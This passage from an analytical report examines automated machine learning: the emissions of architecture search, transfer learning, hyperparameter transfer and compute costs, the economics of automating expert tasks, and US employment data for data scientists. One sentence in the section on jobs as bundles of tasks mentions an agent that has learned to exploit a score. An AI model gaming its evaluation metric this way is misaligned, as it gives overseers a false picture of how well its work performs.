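Patterson and most of the co-authors worked at Google, and some had helped to design the search, so they had a reason to want a low figure. But they also had the records, and their published figures are consistent with each other. The search used 200 processors drawing 208 watts each for 6.8 days. With 10% added for cooling and other overheads, that is about 7.5 megawatt-hours, or 3.2 tonnes of emissions at the carbon intensity they give for the data centre. Patterson and colleagues don't call the error careless,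 because the original paper didn't make the proxy task obvious.

A search is usually run once for a whole type of problem, not for each model trained, as press coverage had wrongly suggested. When Google used the Evolved Transformer in a chatbot called Meena, the more efficient design cut training emissions by 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. Google released the design, so others could get the same saving without repeating the search. A company with spare processors can therefore run a search that benefits people who could not have run it themselves.

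### Thomas's objection to Google's claims

If one search can serve many users, most of them don't need to run their own. Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning and publishes free software for it, made this objection to Google in 2018. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said he hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design new neural networks for their particular needs, and Thomas asked whether they needed new networks.

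The alternative was transfer learning, which means adapting a network already trained on a large dataset to a new task. A network trained on millions of photographs has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, so it may need only a few hundred examples to recognize a new kind of animal. Thomas saw no evidence that most datasets need their own architecture, which is the premise of running a search for every problem. A new architecture also has to be trained from scratch.

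Thomas also pointed to Google's commercial interest. If good results depended on computing power, customers would have to buy it from companies like Google. About a month before Dean suggested using a hundred times more computation, he had co-written the ENAS paper, which cut the computation needed for architecture search a thousandfold.

Fast Forward Labs (2018), an applied research group, took up fast.ai's point that August and noted that Google's product page credited both transfer learning and architecture search. Customers therefore could not tell how much of their results came from the search. The following year, Thomas gave a keynote at the AutoML research community's own workshop. In the talk's abstract, *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, Thomas (2019) says that fast.ai had helped that many people without any methods from the AutoML literature. The number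 is little evidence of how good their models were, and fast.ai was promoting its own approach. But practice has largely moved toward that approach. Google now directs its former AutoML customers for text and video to tuning Gemini, which is a form of transfer learning.

Adapting an existing large model removes the cost of the search for most users, but it makes them depend on whoever trains that model. Training it takes far more compute than Zoph and Le used.

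### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Companies that train large models also avoid searching for the best settings at full size. With ordinary methods, though, they can't reliably tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, because the best settings change with size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, widened a simple image network from 256 units per layer to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by a factor of about ten, and the small network's best rate worked very badly in the large one.

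A tiny network shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input x by n first-layer weights u₁ to uₙ, multiplies each result by a second-layer weight v₁ to vₙ, and adds everything up:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ)x.

A training step changes each v by an amount θ times the matching u, where θ depends on the learning rate and the error. This changes the output by

θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)x.

If the u weights start with an average square of 1, the sum in brackets is about n, and the output moves by about θnx. So at the same learning rate, the output of the network with 8,192 units moves 32 times as far as the output of the one with 256. Lowering the rate for the whole network would prevent this, but then the first layer would hardly learn.

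Yang and colleagues' scheme, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), instead scales the learning rate and starting weights of each layer separately. In the tiny network, μP divides the learning rate for the v weights by n, so the output moves by about θx whatever the width. It raises the rate for the u weights so that they keep learning too. Because each layer's pace of learning no longer depends on width, the best overall rate for a narrow network is also close to the best for a wide one. Copying settings from the narrow network to the wide one is called μTransfer.

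Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning cost 7% as much as training the large model once, whereas 60 full-size trials would have cost as much as 60 such training runs. The comparison with GPT-3 doesn't show how close the copied settings came to the best possible ones. Settings that prevent memorisation, such as weight decay, don't transfer reliably, so the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on a small dataset.

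Microsoft released the software free, and others have used the method successfully. *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video model, found that learning rates chosen at 30 million parameters needed little adjustment at one billion. But errors in transfer can waste a lot of compute. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model with correctly scaled learning rates matched a baseline given 1.58 times its compute, but without the scaling it matched only a baseline given 0.70 times its compute. The gap was small in the smallest models and grew with size, so a laboratory that tested only small models could have missed it.

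### Formulas fitted to thousands of runs

Another approach is to train many models of different sizes, record which settings work best, and fit a formula. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU-hours at a cost of more than $1 million. Their result, called Step Law, gives the best learning rate η and batch size B for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word:

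η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 × D^(0.571).

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law's formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The learning rate doubles with ten times as much text and falls to about a fifth of its value with ten times as many parameters. Step Law's predicted settings gave a loss (the error that training reduces) within 0.09% of the best found by exhaustive search.

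Researchers without a million GPU-hours can now calculate these settings on a phone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a method for converting the size of a training run into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ operations per GPU-hour × price per GPU-hour.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the billion-parameter model needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 running at a quarter of its theoretical speed, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume, does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. The run takes about 670 GPU-hours and costs about $1,850. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained 120 models of this size to find the best settings, which would cost about $220,000 at the same price.

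*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. If the four GPUs were as fast as H100s, the researcher could train the billion-parameter model in a week, but the 120 runs would take more than two years.

But a formula may not work for a different way of training. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted their own in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* and found that the best learning rate falls by more than half when the amount of text grows tenfold, whereas Step Law doubles it. Both may be right, because the two teams trained their models differently. Li, Zheng and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually during training and let the batch size grow with the data, while Zhou and colleagues kept both constant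 after a short warm-up. A novice who took a formula from a search engine could easily get the wrong rate, whereas an expert would know to check the training schedule first.

Zhou and colleagues also found that their formula gave better results than μTransfer on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese, using models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) warns that fitted formulas may fail outside the range of the original experiments and that fitting them itself requires expensive searches. Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted Step Law to models of up to a billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

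### What the frontier laboratories keep private

Publishing a formula helps people who can afford one training run but not a hundred. It does little for those who can't afford even one. Leading laboratories may also already have better formulas, fitted to their own methods and to much larger models. Outsiders can't check this, because companies rarely publish even how they divide their compute between experiments and final runs.

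Denain and Wu pieced together estimates for three companies from media reports, stock-market filings and the sizes of released models.

| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Searches for good settings are only part of this spending. The estimates are uncertain, but they show that the headline price of a frontier model leaves out most of its development cost.

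A company at the frontier has to pay for many experiments that fail. A follower who learns which ones succeeded, from papers, rumours or the behaviour of the released model, can skip much of that expense, so laboratories have a clear reason to keep their results secret. Denain and Wu expected these savings to let followers spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, so the evidence is inconclusive.

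Records of past experiments may also become more useful. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes a model that predicts the result of a training run from the logs of many different earlier runs, without assuming a formula in advance. The largest laboratories run the most experiments, so they have the most logs and can probably train the best predictors. Academic researchers can narrow the gap by pooling their logs. Li, Zheng and colleagues promised to release all their measurements, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) comes with a public collection of training records.

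### The compute divide in research

Studies of publications suggest that rising compute needs have helped companies and hurt universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, found that companies' share of deep-learning papers at ten leading AI conferences had risen steadily, and faster after 2012. Large technology companies seemed to account for most of the rise. A paper with even one company co-author counts towards this share, so part of the increase could come from collaboration with universities.

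Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, looked for a more direct link between compute and academic participation by counting compute-related words in paper abstracts. In language modelling, a 10% increase in such words was associated with a 2.76% fall in the representation of academic-only teams. Academics were moving to topics that need less compute, or building on models that companies had trained and released. Words in an abstract are an indirect measure of computing power, but the pattern fits what academics report about their budgets.

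*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to appear at top venues. By contrast, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that the growth in language research came mainly from newer processors and medium-sized groups of GPUs, rather than a general move to huge clusters. But only about half of the papers in its 2025 sample reported both the type and number of GPUs. It also sampled only papers accepted at leading conferences, so it excludes projects that researchers abandoned for lack of compute.

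Access to computing is also unequal among universities. Between 2014 and 2023, the most research-intensive universities in the United States accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and about three-quarters of the computing time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* argues that new public money is unlikely to help unless researchers at poorer institutions also learn how to use the machines.

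None of these studies separates the cost of automated search from the cost of training. Large language models would be expensive to train even if experts guessed every setting correctly. The studies support the claim that compute limits who does certain kinds of research, but they are weak evidence that AutoML is the cause.

### Renting from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Those who lack computers can rent them, but it then matters who owns them. In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) argue that AI's move from research into ordinary industry has created new dependencies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They traced the three companies' investments, acquisitions and partnerships, and examined how their cloud platforms support AI products. Luitse's account of Cloud AutoML describes one such dependence in detail. Neither study measures what it would cost a customer to leave its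 cloud provider.

That cost depends on what the customer rents. If the clinic rents a processor and runs a free library on it, the finished model is a file the clinic can move to another provider or to its own computer. The market for plain processors is also fairly competitive. The October sample of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers, and GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* tracks more than 35. If the clinic uses a managed service that runs the search and hosts the model, leaving may mean rebuilding the model, as some of Google's customers found when the company closed its AutoML service for text.

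Ownership of AI hardware is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, so a leading AI laboratory can depend on companies that sometimes compete with it.

### Small tasks and frontier models

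For small tasks, the entrenchment argument is mostly wrong about cost. Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can afford a 57-cent search, and TabPFN often makes a search unnecessary. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can be adapted to classify text or images for less than the price of a laptop. According to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 findings, open models small enough to run on a personal computer trail frontier models by less than a year in ability.

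Users still depend on whoever trains these models. TabPFN's developers require a separate licence for commercial use, and the companies behind open-weight models could stop releasing new ones. Users would keep the files they had already downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated. The clinic will spend far more on wages for whoever prepares the data and spots the fee column than on compute.

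The argument holds at the frontier, although the main expense there is training and experiments rather than a search over full-size models. Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continues, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Repeating an older training run becomes much cheaper over time. By Denain and Wu's method, a run the size of GPT-3's, the largest of its kind in 2020, would now cost about $1 million in rented H100s. But competing with current models is still expensive. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

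Skill still matters in developing large models. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs in the models that Cottier and colleagues studied. Experts decide which small experiments are worth running and whether the results will hold for a model thousands of times larger, and more compute lets them test more of their ideas. If agents take over that work, a laboratory could run as many good experiments as its processors allow, so the number of processors would matter more than it does today.

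## Economic models: what automating an expert task does to a job

Paying skilled staff is a large part of the cost of developing a model, so a tool that takes over some of their work affects both their pay and the price of the model. In most economic theories of automation, a job can survive the automation of some of its tasks, but the theories differ on whether its workers end up better off.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

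Economists usually model a job as a bundle of tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe what happens when machines take over some of them. Workers lose those tasks, an effect called displacement. Production also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. New technology can also create new tasks, an effect called reinstatement.

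A machine-learning engineer who used to choose learning rates by hand loses that work to an automated search. If models become cheaper as a result, companies may order more of them, and someone has to define each new problem and check its data. The engineer may also get new work, such as writing instructions for coding agents or correcting a score that an agent has learned to exploit.

New tasks don't always make up for those lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over roughly three decades to faster automation of workers' tasks, weaker creation of new ones and slower productivity growth. But *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that new work creates new kinds of expertise, which earn a wage premium.

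### Who can do the tasks that remain

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that whether automation raises or lowers pay in a job can depend on how hard the automated tasks were, not just how many there were. In their theory, each worker has a level of expertise and can do any task at or below it. Workers must do every task in their job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the job.

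If software takes over the easier tasks in a job, workers produce more, the job still requires the same expertise, and pay rises. The average task becomes harder, and employment shrinks relative to other jobs. If software takes over the hardest tasks, less qualified people can do what is left, and employment rises. The new entrants earn more than they did before, while the pay of those already in the job falls.

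Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks and kept counting and stocking. Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
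| US employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

To test the theory more widely, they compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. They used a language model's numerical representations of the text to match tasks worded differently in the two sources, and so identified which tasks each job had lost, kept or gained. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were.

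When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, compared with other occupations. Gaining tasks had a separate effect, raising employment and pay.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Pay moved in the predicted direction, whether up or down. The employment result was weaker, and was indistinguishable from zero until they dropped four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators. Machines had taken over nearly all the work in those jobs, whereas the theory assumes that some work always remains for people. The theory is therefore a better guide to partial automation than to the disappearance of a job.

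### Is tuning an expert task or a chore?

For engineers, the theory gives opposite predictions depending on how hard tuning is compared with the rest of their work.

Tuning is probably an expert task. Experienced people tuned clearly better than novices in Anand and colleagues' experiment, and the resident in Montreal nearly matched an AI researcher once a platform did the modelling. If tuning kept such people from building models, automating it should bring more of them in and lower specialists' pay. Google's promise to less-skilled engineers therefore implies a loss for more skilled ones, unless demand for their work grows enough to offset it.

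Tuning may be a chore, since a search can do it with little knowledge. Even random search matched or beat experienced researchers on most of Bergstra and Bengio's datasets. Experienced teams also use automated tuning more than new teams do, as we would expect if tuning were a chore. If so, engineers resemble the accounting clerks, because their remaining work includes tasks a search can't do, such as spotting leaks like the clinic's fee column.

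For people who build models full-time, the evidence favours the view that tuning is a chore. In the theory, only the hardest remaining task limits who can do the job, and framing a problem or testing a model properly is at least as hard as tuning. But Autor and Thompson's data use the average expertise of all of a job's tasks. Engineers also spend many hours cleaning data, which takes less training than tuning, so removing tuning could lower the average even though the hardest task remains. Language models may then raise it by taking over data cleaning, the kind of work on which GPT-4 helped consultants most in Wiles and colleagues' trial.

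Tuning can still be the barrier for outsiders. The manager of the clinic knows how it records fees but not how to set a learning rate. For simplicity, the theory ranks everyone on one scale of expertise, which hides the difference between these two kinds of knowledge. The same tool could let the manager build a rough model and leave the engineer with harder work. Similarly, Autor and Thompson (2026) say in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI in general can raise the barriers to elite occupations while widening access.

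Their measure of expertise is unlikely to settle the matter. It relies on a 1995 guide to word frequency, which probably doesn't contain "hyperparameter", and the main analysis leaves out words that aren't in the guide. The measure also underrates technical tasks described in ordinary words such as "test" and "develop", so "adjusts settings to improve results" would look like work anybody could do.

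### How much demand would have to grow

Autor and Thompson assume that demand is elastic, meaning that when automation makes a job's output cheaper, customers buy so much more that total spending on it rises. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because their customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The same could happen to engineers if demand for their work doesn't grow enough.

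Suppose a firm builds and sells 100 models a year, and each takes an engineer 40 hours, including 10 hours of tuning. A tool that removes nine of the tuning hours cuts labour per model to 31 hours, a fall of 9/40 = 22.5%. The firm then needs 3,100 hours of work a year instead of 4,000. To keep all its engineers busy, it has to sell 4,000/31 = 129 models, or 29% more.

Whether it can do so depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If ε is constant,

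new sales ÷ old sales = (new price ÷ old price)^(−ε).

If labour is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by 22.5%. With ε = 1, sales rise by 1/0.775 − 1 = 29%, exactly enough to keep the firm's hours unchanged. With ε = 0.5, sales rise by 14% and the firm needs 12% fewer hours. With ε = 2, sales rise by 66% and it needs 29% more hours. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the same rule for automation in general: employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below.

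The cost of compute changes the threshold because customers pay for processors as well as labour, so a given saving in labour lowers the price by a smaller percentage. The tool may also use more compute than the engineer did. The table uses an assumed engineer cost of $100 an hour. Its last row also uses the fine-tuning price from October, $8.22 per trial, and assumed counts of 60 trials for the software and five for an expert.

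| | Cost per model before | Cost per model after | Elasticity that keeps employment steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | $4,000 | $3,100 | 1.0 |
| $1,000 of compute, unchanged | $5,000 | $4,100 | 1.3 |
| $1,000 of compute, halved by a better search | $5,000 | $3,600 | 0.8 |
| Five trials replaced by 60 | $4,041 | $3,593 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the tool saves $900 in wages, but half of that goes to extra trials. The price falls by only 11%, and sales still have to rise by 29%. If the extra compute cost nearly $900, the price would hardly fall, and the firm would need fewer engineers almost regardless of how customers responded to price. For a small table like the clinic's, where compute costs almost nothing, the threshold stays close to one.

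For very large models, labour may be a small part of the cost. If it were 10%, the same saving in hours would cut the price by about 2%, and the elasticity of demand would have to be around 11 to keep total hours of work from falling. Engineers' jobs on such projects depend more on the price of compute, or on quality improvements that attract customers at the old price.

There are some signs of unmet demand, such as the telecommunications manager's small prediction problems and the minor advertising models that experts rarely get round to, but these anecdotes don't give an elasticity of demand.

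More models also don't necessarily mean more work for engineers. If demand in the example rose by the full 29% but business analysts built half of the extra models themselves, the engineers' hours would still fall by 11%. Wider access helps the analysts and their employers, but it also shifts to analysts some of the new work that would have kept engineers employed.

### Bottlenecks

The example assumes that an engineer who could save nine hours on a model will spend nine fewer hours on it, but the engineer might instead use that time to improve the model. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the whole. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Building a model is partly like this, because excellent tuning is worthless if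 the data contain a leak.

Suppose the engineer's 40 hours go equally to four tasks: preparing data, building features, tuning and testing. Let the quality of each task be one-tenth of the hours spent on it. Each then has a quality of 1, and so does the finished model, because 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a tool does all the tuning with quality θ, the engineer can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three tasks, and the quality of the model becomes

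θ × (4/3)³ = 2.37θ.

The model improves as long as θ is above 0.42, so even a tool less than half as good as the engineer can help, because it frees the engineer's time for the tasks that limit the result. The engineer becomes more productive, and pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up its automatable tasks, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

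The figure of 0.42 is probably too optimistic for machine learning, since quality rarely grows in proportion to the time spent. Someone who doesn't know that a fee column can leak may not find out by looking at it for three more hours. But workers do shift their effort in practice. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who scanned goods and took payment. Those who scanned faster took longer over payment, and the experiment supported the idea that automating one task leads people to put more effort into the other.

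The gains go to people who can do the remaining tasks. *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation of AI automation, assumes by default that workers move freely from automated tasks to the rest. Its alternative setting assumes they can't move at all. An engineer whose main skill was tuning might be somewhere in between. In the simulation, bottlenecks are strongest when other tasks are poor substitutes for the ones machines can't do.

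Firms have more reason to automate a bottleneck task when it is valuable. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers’ wages*, quotes Acemoglu as saying that higher wages make automation more attractive to firms. Imas adds that firms gain most from automating the last human task in a job, because only then can they save the whole salary. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs would become increasingly valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Jobs with many different tasks, like the engineer's, are safer from a tool that automates one task at a time.

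Coding agents may weaken that protection because they can carry out several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that when AI can do this, firms won't always give each step to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. A company might let an agent build features, then tune and test the model in one run, even if an engineer would do the testing better.

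If AI eventually becomes able to do all valuable work, bottlenecks offer workers no lasting protection. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that the economy would then automate every task essential to growth, and wages would approach the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. For example, if an agent needed five hours on an H100 to do what an engineer does in one, the engineer's wage would approach about $14 an hour at October's H100 price. The transition could be slow. In one case in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), where machines improve as they gather data, people's share of tasks shrinks only gradually, although wages still stagnate in the long run.

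### What would tell the theories apart

The theories predict different outcomes for pay, employment and the training of new hires. The pay and employment entries in the first two rows follow lecture slides from MIT (2026). The slides cover an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks, the same share that tuning takes up in the worked example.

| | Pay | Number of engineers | Training of new hires |
|---|---|---|---|
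| Tuning was an expert task | Flat or lower | Higher | Less |
| Tuning was a chore | Higher | Flat or lower | More |
| Demand for models hardly grows | Lower | Lower | Little change |
| Engineers move to bottleneck tasks | Higher until machines do those too | Depends on demand | Depends on the tasks left |

Employment data alone can't distinguish the second row from the third, but pay and the number of models that firms build can help. The second and fourth rows both predict higher pay, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to know how engineers use the time they save and whether their models work better after deployment. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans calls for this kind of data: the hours people spend on each task before and after adoption, the quality of the remaining work, and vacancies for new specialist roles. Comparing teams that adopt a tool with similar teams that don't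 would help to separate its effect from other changes in AI.

Average pay can mislead because it rises when lower-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a team has a senior engineer on $250,000 and two juniors on $130,000 who do most of the tuning. If the company automates the tuning and lets the juniors go, average pay rises from $170,000 to $250,000, although nobody has had a raise. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows how a firm that redesigns its jobs can keep a top job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the extreme case near full automation, where the few remaining jobs may pay very well while total labour income collapses. Researchers therefore need to follow individual engineers, including those who leave, and measure total pay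 as well as average pay.

If pay and employment both rise, neither version of the expertise theory explains it alone. A more likely reason would be that demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of people who can build it, which could hide the effect of automated tuning, whether that effect is positive or negative.

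## Employment records: jobs, pay and hiring for machine-learning engineers

In theory, automated tuning could either raise or lower the number of engineers and their pay. Payroll records, official statistics and company filings show how both have changed since the tools appeared. The target date of one well-known forecast from the early years of AutoML has also passed.

### What Gartner predicted for 2020

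In January 2017, the technology advisory firm Gartner (2017) predicted that software would automate more than 40% of data science tasks by 2020. It also expected "citizen data scientists" to produce a larger amount of advanced analysis than professional data scientists by 2019. Gartner used the term for people who build predictive models but whose main job is outside statistics and analytics.

Gartner predicted that companies would need fewer data scientists for the same amount of work, but that every advanced project would still need at least one or two, and that professionals would move on to more complex analysis. A trade news site reported the forecast the same day under a stronger headline, *AI set to replace data scientist jobs now too* (2017), though the article itself largely matched Gartner's prediction.

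Gartner's numbers are hard to check because its announcement did not list the tasks or explain how to count them. In van der Blom and colleagues' larger survey, published in 2021, only about a third of machine-learning teams had mostly or completely automated model selection and tuning. Software handles those tasks better than most others in data science, so Gartner's prediction that 40% of all tasks would be automated by 2020 was probably too high. Its prediction about citizen data scientists is also hard to check, because nobody counts analyses. Surveys and interviews from those years found that mainly experienced people used AutoML, which counts against that prediction, though these studies probably missed many untrained users.

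The headline is easier to test, since replacing data scientists should have reduced their number.

### Official counts and pay

The United States had 202,900 data scientists in 2023, according to *Data Scientists*, a page in the government job database O*NET OnLine. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, also titled *Data Scientists*, gives 245,900 for 2024, a rise of 21% in a year. Some of the rise may be relabelling, because a company can turn an analyst into a data scientist by changing a job title. The exact growth rate is also uncertain because the two figures come from separate editions of the Bureau's projections. But there is no sign in these figures that software was replacing data scientists.

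Median pay for data scientists also rose 6.8% before inflation, from $112,590 in May 2024 to $120,230 a year later, according to Bureau figures relayed by WageDex's *Career Outlook*. This increase may overstate the raises individuals received, since a median also rises when companies hire fewer low-paid juniors.

Machine-learning engineers have no category of their own in these statistics. Depending on their duties, the Bureau may count them as data scientists, as software developers (median pay $131,450 in 2024, a figure that includes testers) or as computer and information research scientists ($140,910). The data scientist category also covers more than model-building. Its profile lists five typical duties, and AutoML mostly helps with one, which is creating, testing and updating models. The others are finding suitable data, collecting and analysing it, presenting the findings, and advising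 the business. Insurance companies employ about as many data scientists as computer services firms do.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects strong growth to continue. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) put job growth between 2025 and 2035 at 34.6% for data scientists and 21.8% for computer and information research scientists, against 3.5% for all jobs. But these projections do not show whether AI will replace data scientists, because they assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau says that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries, and it preferred the historical assumption to a speculative one.

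The previous edition projected 82,500 additional data scientist jobs over ten years, or 8,250 a year, but 23,400 openings a year. The other 15,000 or so openings come from people who retire or change occupation. If employers decided not to replace them, there would be far fewer openings for newcomers, even without layoffs.

The latest of these counts covers 2024, and the latest pay figure is from May 2025, when coding agents were only beginning to build models on their own. The official record therefore provides evidence about conventional AutoML and chatbots, but little about the agents that companies such as Meta and Amazon now use.

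### Young workers in exposed jobs

More recent data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The paper follows a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, the economists' term for how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks.

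Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

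The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell in both kinds of job, and among the young they fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations. A small cut in hiring is enough to produce a decline of this size. If 30 of every 100 junior workers at a firm leave or grow too old for the age group each year, and the firm hires only 27, the group shrinks by 3% a year, or about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

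They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They cite three studies from 2025 that also found no general decline in exposed work. Total employment can rise even if employment among workers under 26 falls, because they make up less than a tenth of the sample. If a tenth of an occupation shrinks by 11%, the loss is only about 1% of the whole occupation, which growth among older workers can easily offset.

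A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the Stanford result as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025. Rival explanations include interest rates, remote work and education. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and made companies more cautious about hiring. Education could matter because exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the market for graduates may have weakened for unrelated reasons.

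Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these by comparing occupations that differ in exposure but are alike in the other respect. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
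|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the estimate, which is strong evidence against them as the main cause. Adjusting for education halves it, and the interval then includes both zero and a gap as large as the original estimate, so the result becomes uncertain but is not refuted. It is also unclear whether to adjust for education. The adjustment is right if a weak graduate job market is to blame, but if AI harms graduates in particular, because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

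Another reason for doubt is that employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring depend on the details of the method. People in exposed jobs also tend to start work at 22 or later, so a general hiring freeze would hit young workers hardest in those jobs even if AI had no effect.

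The best evidence that AI affects employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic's usage data separate requests in which its model does a task from those in which it helps a person do one. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where the model mainly does the task. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points. The association weakened with age, and among workers over 40, using the model for help was associated with slightly higher employment. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still present their findings as descriptive rather than causal.

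### Why none of this isolates AutoML

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, it would be little evidence of what automated tuning did to jobs. The exposure scores measure what language models can do, and a data scientist's score would be much the same without Bayesian optimisation. The comparison also begins in November 2022, long after tuning tools began to affect people's work. Auto-WEKA was available a decade before ChatGPT, and Google's AutoML service almost five years before it.

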